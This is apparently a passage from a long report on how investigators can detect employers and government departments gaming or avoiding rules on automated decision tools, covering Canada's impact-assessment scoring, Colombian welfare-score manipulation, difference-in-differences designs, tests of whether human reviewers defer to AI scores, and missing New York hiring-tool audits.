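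The weight test can also cover a tool that hardly matters. If the software's standard deviation were 5 and the others' were 20, weights of 40/20/20/20 would give the software only 8 per cent of the variance, yet the employer would owe an audit. A gap between stated and effective weight is therefore not in itself a sign of bad faith, and many people who write hiring policies have never thought about standard deviations. The evidence of bad faith is stronger if an employer knew about the gap, for instance because its vendor had pointed it out, and then relied on the stated weights to stop its audits.

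The formula for shares no longer works when the criteria are correlated. Suppose one of the other criteria is a recruiter's rating, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the software score. The score then predicts 91 per cent of the variance in the total, up from 84. The extra 7 points are also the software's influence if the recruiter copied the score, but not if she never saw it and noticed the same strengths herself. Past data can't show which happened, but an experiment that changes the score shown to recruiters can.

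Many employers have no formula, and their recruiters weigh everything in their heads. An investigator can estimate the weights by fitting a regression that predicts past interview decisions from the score and the other recorded criteria. The estimates will be wrong if recruiters also relied on an unrecorded factor that tends to accompany a high score.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a form that turns a vague question, how much an automated system could affect people, into a number. Federal departments must complete it for each system covered by the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which does not apply to companies. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, which are decisions that could affect someone's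 legal rights, privileges or interests.

Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide last updated in May 2026, sets out the scoring. The form has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about consultation and safeguards, worth up to 77. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the safeguard points, 15 per cent comes off its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's impact level. The main duties that come with each level are described in a staff review of the directive, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*:

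| Impact level | Score | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| I (little to none) | 0–25% | None of those below |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | Peer review by experts, public notice, explanations for refusals |
| III (high) | 51–75% | A person makes the final decision; a contingency plan |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least those of Level III |

The cutoffs between levels are notches. A department whose score rises from 50 to 51 per cent must have a person make every final decision, which could cancel much of the saving from automation.

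The safeguard score also has a notch. A system with 44 to 49 risk points is normally at Level II. Raising the department's safeguard score from 61 to 62 points takes it past the 80 per cent mark, and the resulting deduction brings even 49 risk points down to about 42, or 24.6 per cent, which is Level I. One safeguard point can therefore remove the need for peer review. An analyst should look for a cluster of systems at 62 safeguard points, as well as one just below each level's cutoff.

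Departments have plenty of room to adjust their answers. Kaye (2024) notes in *AI Governance on the Ground* that the scores rely on self-assessment. The Government of Canada's online form, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, displays the current score and level, and under its instructions teams can use it as many times as they need. This helps teams see which features make their designs risky, but it would equally help a team work out which answer to change. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of Canada's system for sorting visa applications, counted only nine risk questions that call for a long written explanation, so outsiders have little to check the other 56 answers against.

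The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. A department that has never looked into a risk can therefore score lower than one that looked and found a problem.

### What the published scores could show

Nobody seems to have published an analysis of how the Canadian scores are distributed, so there is no evidence either way on whether they cluster below the cutoffs. An analyst could compile the scores from the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*, which offers assessments as PDFs and machine-readable JSON files. But the sample would be small. Kaye counted 22 published assessments in August 2024, nearly half from the immigration department. If 22 scores were spread evenly between 10 and 60 per cent, only about four would be within five points of the first cutoff, and all four would fall below it by chance one time in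 16.

The levels alone are not much help in detecting gaming. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a member of Parliament, lists the department's seven published assessments, all at Level II. None of the systems therefore had to meet the Level III requirement that a human make the final decision. But the reply gives no scores, and Level II covers a wide range. Seven scores around 35 per cent would be unremarkable, while seven at 49 or 50 would be hard to explain by chance.

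Anyone pooling the scores must first convert them to percentages, because the maximum in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has changed from 126 risk points in an earlier edition to 169 now. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a claims recalculation system gives a score of 30 and a rating of Level I. That score is just below the cutoff on the older scale, at 24 per cent, but well below it on the current scale, at 18 per cent.

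With so few cases, individual assessments are more informative than a histogram. Departments must complete the form twice, at the start of design and again before launch, and publish the second version. An investigator could ask for the first. If the score fell from 46 points (Level II) to 41 (Level I), the department should be able to explain each changed answer by a change in the system. The investigator could also have someone independent fill in the form from the system's technical documents and compare the result with the department's score.

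Neither check would find a department that avoided the form by deciding that its system doesn't support any decision. Its system might still appear in a list compiled for another purpose, such as the federal register of 409 AI systems analysed in *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026).

### A poverty score in Colombia

The strongest evidence that people who fill in forms respond to a cutoff comes from a Colombian welfare programme. It concerns poverty scores, so it applies to AI assessments only by analogy.

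In the 1990s Colombia began interviewing households door to door and giving each family a score from 0 (the poorest) to 100. The score was a weighted average of answers about housing, utilities, education and family members. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the scoring software, but municipal officials ran the interviews and processed the answers. Camacho and Conover examined records from 1994 to 2003 for about 18 million people in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2010), a draft of a paper they published in 2011.

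Sometime after July 1997, the government gave municipal officials a pamphlet containing the formula. Before then, there was no reliable jump in the number of families at 47. From 1998 there was a sharp drop just above 47, which grew over the following years.

To check whether the economy could explain the jump, Camacho and Conover calculated the same score from national household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003. Nobody gained anything from a low score in those surveys, and the distributions were smooth. They also checked whether officials had got better at finding poor families. The number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods had stayed fairly constant, so better targeting could not explain the jump either.

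When Camacho and Conover recalculated each score from the recorded answers, it usually matched the official one, so most of the manipulation had happened in the answers. They then looked for families in the same municipality and month with almost identical answers. They flagged about 415,000 people, of whom 97 per cent were below the threshold, compared with about half the population in the 1993 survey. In one municipality, about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods had interviews on a single day, and all scored 31. They had the same recorded schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor and data-entry clerk.

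That pattern suggests that officials, not families, were behind much of the manipulation. Camacho and Conover argue that local politicians were trading eligibility for votes. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were closer, and it appears to have been smaller where more people read newspapers or belonged to community organisations.

Before 1998 many people thought that an interview alone made a family eligible, and the number of interviews rose sharply around elections. Officials were already using the programme for political advantage, but the scores showed no sign of it at 47 because officials didn't yet know how to produce that score. A smooth distribution in the first years of a scoring system may therefore show only that people haven't worked out the formula.

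Canadian departments have never had that problem, since the scoring method has always been public. This makes avoidance easier, but it also leaves no earlier period, before departments knew the method, to compare with. A change in the scoring could provide that comparison instead. When the government adds questions or changes the points, a system's percentage should move. If systems that were just below a cutoff under the old version are all just below it under the new one, someone may be adjusting the answers to fit.

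The Colombian officials filled in forms for millions of families and could offer each family something valuable. A Canadian department, by contrast, completes only a handful of forms, signs each one and publishes the result.

### Comparing before and after

Where there is no score at all, an investigator can still measure how deployers changed when a law began. A simple before-and-after comparison is unreliable because hiring practices change all the time. The usual solution is to subtract the change over the same period in a place without the law. Economists call this difference-in-differences:

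δ = (Ȳ_T,after − Ȳ_T,before) − (Ȳ_C,after − Ȳ_C,before)

Ȳ is the average of whatever the investigator measures, T is the place with the law, C is the comparison place, and δ is the estimated effect.

The measure has to come from dated records, such as old versions of hiring workflows, vendors' product descriptions and contracts. To turn the text into data, two people can read each document without knowing its date or city and record, for example, whether the software ranks applicants. But a vendor may replace "ranks your candidates" with "highlights relevant experience" without changing the software.

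The investigator therefore needs one measure of what the documents say and another of what happens to applicants. These figures are invented, with 200 employers in each city and period:

| Measure | New York before | New York after | Comparison city before | Comparison city after | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers whose policy gives the software the largest weight | 60% | 35% | 58% | 53% | −20 points |
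| Interviews that go to the software's top scorers | 78% | 76% | 77% | 76% | −1 point |

The law seems to have caused a fifth of New York employers to change their written weights, but almost the same people still get interviews. This is the pattern gaming would produce, since honest redesign would have lowered the second measure as well. An investigator should check the second measure separately for the employers that changed their weights, because the average also includes those that didn't.

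If the samples are independent, the 95 per cent range for the first estimate is roughly −34 to −6 points. The true uncertainty is greater, because only one city has the law and anything else that happened in New York that year would affect all its employers together. A better check is to repeat the calculation for, say, 20 other cities as though each had passed the law. If New York's drop is the largest of the 21, that would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time.

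The estimate also depends on several assumptions:

- **Parallel trends.** Without the law, both cities would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe this directly, but if the gap between them was steady for several years beforehand, the assumption is more believable.
- **No early response.** Employers didn't change before the "before" period ended. New York passed its law in December 2021 and started enforcing it on 5 July 2023, so a baseline from spring 2023 would include employers that had already reacted. The baseline should come from 2021 or earlier.
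- **No spillover.** The law didn't affect the comparison city. If a vendor redesigns its product for New York and ships the new version everywhere, both cities change and δ comes out too small.
- **The same kinds of employers in both periods.** If heavy users of scoring software stop hiring in New York, the average falls although no employer has changed its process.

An investigator could also compare jobs within one company, since New York's law depends on where the job is based. This controls for anything that affects the whole company, such as a new head of recruitment. The comparison would easily detect one employer in *Null Compliance*, which used such tools elsewhere but not for its New York jobs. It would miss a company that rewrote a single nationwide hiring policy because of New York's law, since the change would apply to all its jobs.

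Camacho and Conover similarly used household surveys as their comparison group. The surveys covered the same years and were scored with the same formula, but respondents gained nothing from a low score.

The next opportunity comes on 1 January 2027, when Colorado's and California's rules both take effect. In early December 2026, less than four weeks were left to save product pages, job advertisements and contract terms from before that date. Even those records are not an untouched baseline, because some companies may have begun preparing when Colorado passed its earlier AI law in 2024. Some Colorado employers may also respond months after the official start, because the date when enforcement can begin is in dispute.

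### Why a vague line may leave no spike

Comparisons over time are especially important when the trigger is a phrase, because deployers disagree about where the line is. Suppose someone could measure each tool's influence on decisions from 0 to 100, and without a rule 2,000 deployers would be spread evenly along that scale. A rule then leads 240 of those above 60 to reduce their tools' influence. If the line is clearly at 60, they all stop just below it. If the line is a phrase, one lawyer may think anything above 20 is risky while another is comfortable with 59, so the 240 end up spread between 20 and 60.

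| Tool's influence | No rule | Clear line at 60 | Vague line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 20–40 | 400 | 400 | 520 |
| 40–55 | 300 | 300 | 390 |
| 55–60 | 100 | 340 | 130 |
| 60–100 | 800 | 560 | 560 |

With a clear line, the band just below 60 has more than three times the usual number of deployers, while with a vague one, every band from 20 to 60 has 30 per cent more than usual. An analyst who had never seen the original distribution could easily think deployers had always been spread that second way. But average influence has fallen from about 50 to 45, which a before-and-after comparison could detect if the sample were large enough.

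The numbers are made up, and nobody seems to have tested the idea on rules about automated decisions. Colorado's two proposed standards differ on whether a factor still counts when others matter much more, which gives a sense of how far apart the advice could be.

Deployers also respond in different ways. One employer rewrites its weights, another hides the score and a third adds a reviewer. A chart of stated weights would show only the first response, so even a well-defined measure can miss most of the responses. An investigator who finds no spike therefore has little evidence about whether deployers are gaming a worded trigger.

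### Choosing a design

The right design depends mainly on whether the investigator is judging one deployer or a whole group, and on which records exist.

| Records available | Design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One employer's formula and past applicants' marks | Calculate the software's effective weight | Can't tell copying from honest agreement |
| One employer's past decisions but no formula | Estimate the weights by regression | Misses factors nobody recorded |
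| Written formulas from hundreds of employers | Look for a heap where the software's weight ties with the largest other weight | Equal weights are popular anyway |
| Hundreds of scores from an official form | Look for bunching below each cutoff | People may adjust the answers without leaving a heap |
| A few dozen scores | Compare early and final versions, and have an outsider redo the form | Slow, and needs access to technical documents |
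| Dated records from places with and without the law | Difference-in-differences | Early responses and spillover between places |
| Dated records from one place only | Before-and-after comparison, as a lead to follow up | Anything else that changed at the time could be the cause |

For a complaint about a single employer, effective weight is usually the measure to start with, because it takes an afternoon to calculate once the marks are available. If the software accounts for 20 per cent of the variance and the recruiters never saw its score, the complaint is probably weak. If it accounts for 84 per cent, the investigator should ask for the earlier versions of the policy and find out who proposed the change.

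## Testing whether a human reviewer changes the decision

Effective weight can't distinguish recruiters who copy a tool's score from those who independently agree with it, and rules on "substantial assistance" depend on that difference. The tool's causal influence is how much the final decision changes when someone changes or withholds the tool's output. An employer that adds a recruiter has redesigned its process in good faith if this influence falls, and is gaming the rule if it stays about the same.

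Suppose a hiring tool labels each applicant "reject" or "interview". Without seeing the labels, the employer's recruiters would turn down 70 per cent of the applicants labelled "reject". These invented figures show what might happen to that group under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Turned down when the label is shown | Turned down when it is hidden | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label alone decides | 100% | 70% | 30 points |
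| Recruiters decide but mostly follow the label | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| Recruiters decide and mostly ignore the label | 75% | 70% | 5 points |

The tool's influence on this group can't exceed 30 points, because recruiters would turn down the other 70 per cent anyway. The second arrangement is gaming, because the tool keeps 25 of its 30 points even though the employer can truthfully say that a person makes every decision. The third is honest redesign, because the tool keeps 5. The employer could still fall under the rule, since no law sets a figure and a regulator might think that even 5 points is too much.

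Few employers will have hidden their tool's output from anyone, so an investigator usually has to start with the ordinary records of the review.

### Agreement and override rates

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the reviewer's decision matches the tool's, and the override rate is the share in which it differs. Both are simple to calculate from a log, but they are easy to misread.

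Suppose a recruiter and a tool answer the same yes-or-no questions. Each is right 90 per cent of the time, they make their mistakes independently, and the recruiter never sees the tool's output. Both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of cases. Both are wrong, and so give the same answer, in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent. They therefore agree on 82 per cent of cases even though the tool has no influence on the recruiter. If each were right 95 per cent of the time, they would agree on about 90 per cent. Agreement is higher still if the same things mislead both of them, such as a badly written CV.

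The natural override rate also depends on what the tool recommended. If 80 per cent of applicants are unsuitable, the same independent recruiter would overturn about 12 per cent of the tool's rejections but 35 per cent of its recommendations to interview, because a larger share of those recommendations are mistaken when suitable applicants are scarce. An investigator should calculate the two rates separately, and shouldn't be surprised if reviewers overturn few rejections.

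A low override rate is the usual sign of token review, which is human review that formally exists but rarely changes what the tool proposes, but it can also occur when the tool has no influence on reviewers. In the second arrangement above, recruiters override 5 per cent of rejections. They would have the same override rate if they would have turned down 95 per cent of those applicants without the label.

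A high override rate is also weak evidence, because a deployer could tell its reviewers to reverse one decision in ten at random. More overrides don't necessarily mean better decisions, either. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on recruitment software, cites a study of 15 service-sector firms by Hoffman and colleagues (2018), in which more exceptions by managers were associated with worse hires on average.

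The correction rate, or the share of the tool's mistakes that the reviewer fixes, is more informative. Out of 1,000 cases, the tool in the example gets 100 wrong. An independent recruiter would correct about 90 of those, while one who copies the tool would correct none. The rate is hard to measure because the employer has to find out which cases the tool got wrong. An employer could have two experienced recruiters grade a sample of files without seeing the tool's output, or mix in test applications on which the tool makes an obvious mistake.

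### Time per case and the Cigna denials

Review time is most useful as evidence when it is very short, because it limits how much the reviewer could have read. In the best-known example, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in ProPublica in March 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Software picked out claims where the treatment didn't match a list of approved diagnoses, and doctors signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

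Cigna disputed the account, saying that the process speeds up payment for routine tests, involves no AI, and takes place after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. Even so, nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. The figure is strong evidence that the doctors added nothing to the software's result, though it doesn't show how many denials they would have reversed if they had read the files.

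Patients brought a class action in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the reviews were adequate. Any later rulings will be listed on the court's docket.

Longer review times are weaker evidence, because a recruiter can spend ten minutes on a CV looking for reasons to support the score, and a log may count minutes when the file was open but she was at lunch. A short review can also be proper, since it takes seconds to see that an applicant for a nursing job has no licence. Comparing the same reviewer's times across cases helps. If a recruiter spends six minutes on each case where she overrules the tool and eight seconds on each case where she agrees, she probably opens the file only when the recommendation looks odd.

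### What the reviewer saw first

If a recruiter records her judgement before she sees the score, the score can't have shaped that judgement, and the log shows how often she changes her mind afterwards. A recruiter who first disagrees with the tool in 50 cases and then switches to its answer in 40 of them is following the tool.

A log of the reviewer's answers before and after she sees the score may miss some of the tool's influence. She may enter "maybe" for everyone and decide only when the score appears. The tool may already have influenced her by sorting the list or removing most of the applicants. People who have committed to an answer may also be reluctant to change it, so the log could understate how much the score would influence them in the employer's usual process.

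Seeing the score first doesn't prove influence either. It only means that the timestamps can't rule influence out.

### Authority and the Uber rulings

A reviewer who can't overrule the tool can't reduce its influence. Job descriptions are weak evidence of authority, because a recruiter may be allowed to overrule the tool in theory but need a manager's signature each time. An investigator should check the permissions in the software and what happened to reviewers who used them to overrule the tool. According to Byte Back (2026), Colorado's August draft called for the deployer to protect the reviewer from managerial pressure in the reviews that rejected applicants can request.

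Two Dutch courts disagreed about whether Uber's reviewers had made any real difference. Uber used software to detect possible fraud by its drivers. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a law-firm note, reports Uber's explanation that a specialised team investigated each signal and that two employees had to agree before a driver's account was deactivated. The district court accepted this explanation and found "meaningful human intervention".

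The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding on 4 April 2023. According to Fountain Court (2023), a barristers' chambers, the court concluded that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", so the decisions counted as solely automated under the GDPR. Jacob Turner, who wrote the note, has acted for drivers, but Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), from an EU agency, reports the same finding. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers, but that the fourth had not shown enough.

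The drivers won a right to an explanation, but the drivers' union ADCU reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that the district court later found Uber had not complied with the order for two of them. That October 2023 ruling is the latest development Eurofound lists.

One court considered the two-person procedure good enough and the other considered it symbolic, so a deployer shouldn't expect a second signature to be sufficient. Both sides in a dispute like this should want to know how often the team cleared drivers whom the software had flagged. If the team had cleared 2 out of 1,000, Uber would have needed to show that the software was almost never wrong.

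### The Chamber's objection to Colorado's presumption

Colorado's October draft presumed that a tool had materially influenced a decision if, among other conditions, its output was "consistent with the outcome". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this "conflates correlation with causation". A trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the tool would trigger the presumption, so the rule would penalise tools for being accurate.

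For a single decision, the arithmetic supports the Chamber. The independent recruiter described above would trigger this condition in 820 of 1,000 decisions, although the tool influenced none of them. If an investigator initially thinks a recruiter is equally likely to copy the tool every time or to judge independently, one matching decision raises the probability of copying only from 50 to 55 per cent.

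A long run of matches is much stronger evidence. If the reviewer and the system would naturally agree on 82 per cent of cases, they would match 50 times in a row only about once in 20,000 attempts. But if they would naturally agree on 95 per cent, a run that long would happen about once in 13 attempts, so the investigator needs a rough estimate of the natural rate of agreement before drawing a conclusion.

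The deployer can rebut the presumption, which answers the Chamber's objection. Leaving the proof to the deployer seems fair because, unlike a rejected applicant, it has the logs and can hide the score from its own staff. Crenshaw also argued that the presumption would remove the incentive to carry out human review. This is less convincing, since a deployer needs a record of real review to rebut the presumption.

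The Attorney General has since adopted a later version, on 19 November according to Staney (2026) in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, although the rules were not yet final in early December. The passages Staney quotes presume influence when a tool scores or ranks someone and the deployer reviews the output before or during the decision. They don't include the condition about matching the outcome. If the full rule has dropped it too, the Chamber has got rid of the words it disliked, but the presumption is wider, because it also applies when a manager hires someone the tool scored poorly.

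In one example from the adopted rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and also looks at the AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. The grounds for rebuttal resemble those proposed in Standard 2, but also include whether she had "the time reasonably necessary" for the review. A decision that went against the tool also counts toward rebuttal.

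As with Standard 2, recruiters could satisfy most of this and still follow the tool as closely as those in the second arrangement do. The Chamber's distinction between correlation and causation therefore also weakens the rebuttal and the Chamber's preferred test, which would assess the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent review.

### Withholding the output

A deployer can measure influence directly by hiding the tool's output in a random share of cases:

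1. The tool processes every applicant as usual and stores its recommendation.
2. For a random share of applicants, the screen hides the recommendation and everything derived from it, such as highlighted text or the order of the list.
3. Recruiters decide on all the applicants in the normal way.
4. The investigator takes the applicants the tool would reject and compares how many of them recruiters turned down in each group, then does the same for those it would interview.

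For the applicants the tool would reject, the influence is:

influence = P(turned down | label shown) − P(turned down | label hidden)

In the second arrangement this is 95 − 70 = 25 points. Choosing the cases at random makes the two groups alike apart from what the recruiter saw, which removes the problem of natural agreement. A recruiter who agrees with an accurate tool for her own reasons will turn down the same people whether or not she sees the label.

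The tool has to store the hidden recommendations because showing recommendations can change which applicants are rejected without changing the overall rejection rate. Suppose the tool would reject half of all applicants. Showing recruiters its recommendations raises rejections in that half from 70 to 95 per cent and lowers them in the other half from 45 to 20 per cent. Recruiters reject 57.5 per cent of all applicants either way, so someone who looked only at the total would conclude that the tool had no effect.

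The number of cases needed depends mostly on how large the effect is. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rejection rates, each group needs roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The formula gives about 33 cases per group for comparing 95 with 70 per cent, and about 1,250 for comparing 75 with 70 per cent. The formula is only approximate for small groups, so 45 cases per group would be safer than 33 for the first comparison.

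A small test can show that there is an influence but can't measure it precisely. With 33 cases per group, the 95 per cent range around an estimate of 25 percentage points runs from about 8 to 42. Narrowing the range to 5 points either way takes about 400 cases per group.

A deployer may also run a small test of its own and report "no significant difference". If recruiters rejected 70 per cent of each group of 33 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would extend about 22 points either side of zero. The tool could be raising the rejection rate by most of the 30 points possible and still pass. Anyone judging the claim should ask for the confidence interval and ignore the word "significant".

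### Experiments on how far people follow AI advice

Researchers have run similar comparisons with volunteers and, less often, with people at work. Good evidence shows that AI advice can strongly affect decisions, but the size of the effect varies so much that no figure can replace a test at the specific deployer.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington ran one of the experiments closest to a real hiring process. They asked 528 people to choose applicants for 16 occupations, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured a particular race. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. With a biased one, they favoured the same group as the AI in up to 90 per cent of cases, although they had full authority to disagree. The participants were online volunteers with no vacancy to fill, and a recruiter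 who has to work with the new hire may be more careful.

Professional training doesn't remove the effect. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Half received correct advice from a language model on all six practice cases, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three. The first group scored about 85 per cent for diagnostic accuracy and the second about 73 per cent. A doctor who ignored the advice would have scored the same in either group.

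Regulators often ask for explanations of AI recommendations, but these can make reviewers defer more to the AI. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) tested this with 752 people who screened CVs and earned $0.075 for each correct decision. They decided once alone and again after seeing the AI's recommendation. In some cases they also had a relevant fact about the applicant that they knew the AI lacked. Showing the AI's reasoning made people agree with the AI more and use their extra information less. An employer that adds written explanations after testing its tool should therefore test it again.

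People also behave differently when they know they are being monitored. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), 450 remote workers who hoped for further work sorted images with help from an AI that was right 85 per cent of the time. They followed the AI less often when the person evaluating them could see how much they relied on it, and their accuracy fell. Announcing an audit of override rates may therefore raise those rates while the audit lasts.

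A tool can also affect decisions without recommending anything. In a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel with about 70,000 job applicants, either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent conducted the interview, and human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants assigned to the AI interviewer received 12 per cent more job offers. The AI gave the recruiters no score, so a test that hid only scores would not have detected this effect.

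### Ethics and practical limits

Hiding a hiring score for a few weeks does little obvious harm, since applicants are treated as they would have been if the employer had never bought the tool. But two similar people may get different results by chance. In the second arrangement, 30 out of 100 applicants labelled "reject" would get an interview with the label hidden, and only 5 with it shown. The objection to hiding output is much more serious in medicine, because hiding a correct warning could injure a patient.

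A second reader avoids this problem. A randomly chosen colleague reviews the same file without seeing the output, and the employer records her answer but doesn't use it in the decision. At ten minutes a file and $50 an hour, 33 files would cost about $275 and 1,250 files about $10,400, so checking for a large influence is cheap. However, the second reader may take less care because nothing depends on her answer. An employer could also put old applications through review again, but reviewers may take less care for the same reason.

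Other problems can make a live test misleading:

- **Limited places.** If there are only 200 interviews, an applicant who gains one because her label was hidden takes it from someone else. The two groups then affect each other, and it is safer to hide the labels for whole vacancies.
- **Similar decisions by the same person.** If the employer hides labels by recruiter or by vacancy, decisions within each one tend to be alike, so each adds less information. With 20 applicants per vacancy and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the test needs nearly twice as many cases.
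- **Memory.** Recruiters who have used the tool for a year may have learned its preferences and apply them when the label is hidden. The test then understates the tool's influence.
- **Choice.** Letting recruiters decide when to look at the output spoils the comparison. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters had checked the AI's recommendations with vacancies where they had skipped them. Because nobody assigned the vacancies at random, the two sets may have differed from the start.

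Running the test permanently on a tenth of cases would reduce the temptation to behave well for only a few weeks. Detecting the 25-point effect would then take about 270 applicants labelled "reject" instead of 66, but only 27 of them would have their labels hidden.

An outsider can't test a deployer's staff by hiding information from them, but an accident sometimes creates a similar test. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a fault had caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. This is some of the better evidence that human review can work.

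Investigators can also use the design of the screen as a test. If the software shows scores below 40 in red, applicants who score 39 and 40 are nearly identical apart from the colour. A sudden rise in rejections at 39 would be hard to explain unless recruiters were reacting to the display. Checking this requires only past scores and decisions, which a regulator can request.

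## Checking the public record for signs of avoidance

Journalists, researchers and rejected applicants rarely get to see the employer logs needed to test whether a reviewer affects decisions, so they have to start with what employers and governments publish. New York City has the longest record, with audits going back to July 2023. Few employers there publish an audit, and it is very hard to tell why from the public record.

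### Missing audits in New York

*Null Compliance* started with 568 employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. It added large internship providers and the employers whose audits had turned up in a pilot search, removed companies far from the city, and drew 391 at random from the remaining 511. The sample therefore leans towards professional jobs, and a warehouse or restaurant chain may use hiring software differently.

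The sample may also overstate how many employers publish audits. The pilot had found 14 employers with audits, and a random draw of 391 from 511 would pick up about 11 of them. If those 11 were on the list only because of the pilot, the other 380 employers had only about 7 audits between them, or 2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the whole sample.

Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York, 14 had an audit.

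The students missed some audits. Twenty-six employers answered a follow-up email, and two of them supplied an audit that the students hadn't found. If all 391 employers were like those 26, the students would have missed about 30 audits, more than they found. The true number is probably lower, because an employer with an audit to show has more reason to reply.

Most of the study's seven explanations for a missing document can be checked, but usually only with records that the employer, its vendor or its auditor holds:

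| Possible reason | Record that would test it |
|---|---|
| The employer has no such tool | The vendor's customer list, invoices |
| It has never heard of the law | Emails and legal advice from before the inquiry |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Old and new hiring policies, past scores and decisions |
| It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one | Letters to and from auditors |
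| It has an audit but is withholding it | The auditor's invoice and report |
| It notifies applicants by email or post | Messages to real applicants |
| It has posted the documents somewhere obscure | A longer search, or a direct question |

Only the third reason can involve gaming, and even then the employer may simply be right about its tool.

Some employers had posted statements instead of audits. A few wrote that they did not use automated tools in hiring, and others that they did not rely *solely* on them. The second kind of statement is a useful lead because it shows that the employer uses such tools and knows about the issue. It doesn't exempt the employer, since the law also covers a score that counts for more than any other factor. But publishing an audit doesn't prove that the law covers an employer. One employer posted an audit under a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not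 cover its tool.

### Employers that publish once and then stop

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues assembled a larger collection for *Auditing the Audits*. They searched from July 2023 until early November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. The reports covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although according to an industry report more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap does not show how many companies broke the rules, because tracking software may only store CVs and schedule interviews.

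The reports that stopped are more informative. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report for 2024. For some of the other 12, the next report may not have been due when the search ended, and some reports came from software vendors, which the law doesn't require to publish. But an employer that posted an audit in 2023 evidently knew of the law and probably had a tool it thought the law might cover. If it posted nothing the next year, it had most likely dropped the tool, changed its process, or broken the law by skipping an audit. An investigator can ask such an employer what changed after the 2023 audit.

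Anyone who wants to follow employers this way should save the pages early. Employers and auditors often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and Gerchick and colleagues lost one report when it disappeared before they had properly archived it. In 86 per cent of the audits, they also couldn't find the date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose. Without that date, it is hard to tell whether a new audit covers an old tool or its replacement.

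### What lawyers and auditors say employers did

Some employers have stopped using the tools, which is redesign rather than gaming. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) quotes Michael Schulman, a lawyer who had heard from people that the law led them to give up AI processes they had been using. A second lawyer told Law360 that some of his clients had decided that AI tools weren't worth using in New York. Neither lawyer gave numbers, and employers who consult a lawyer may be unusually cautious.

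Other accounts point towards avoidance. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book about hiring algorithms, told Columbia News Service that many employers escape the law by claiming some human involvement. The exemption is narrower than her description suggests, because human involvement doesn't exempt an employer if the score still has the largest weight. An employer who believed that any human involvement was enough could break the law by mistake.

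The auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed in late 2023 were closer to the decisions. One said that the "first hurdle" for many auditors was clients asking whether an audit was a good use of resources. Auditors also had to negotiate with lawyers over whether a system was in scope. Those who knew how the city had drafted the rule said lobbying by vendors and large employers had weakened its definition. Groves and colleagues concluded that most companies considered their tools exempt under it. The interviewees sell audits and related services, so a broader law would bring them customers. A company can also be exempt under a narrow definition without changing anything, so the interviews don't show how many employers rearranged their hiring to become exempt.

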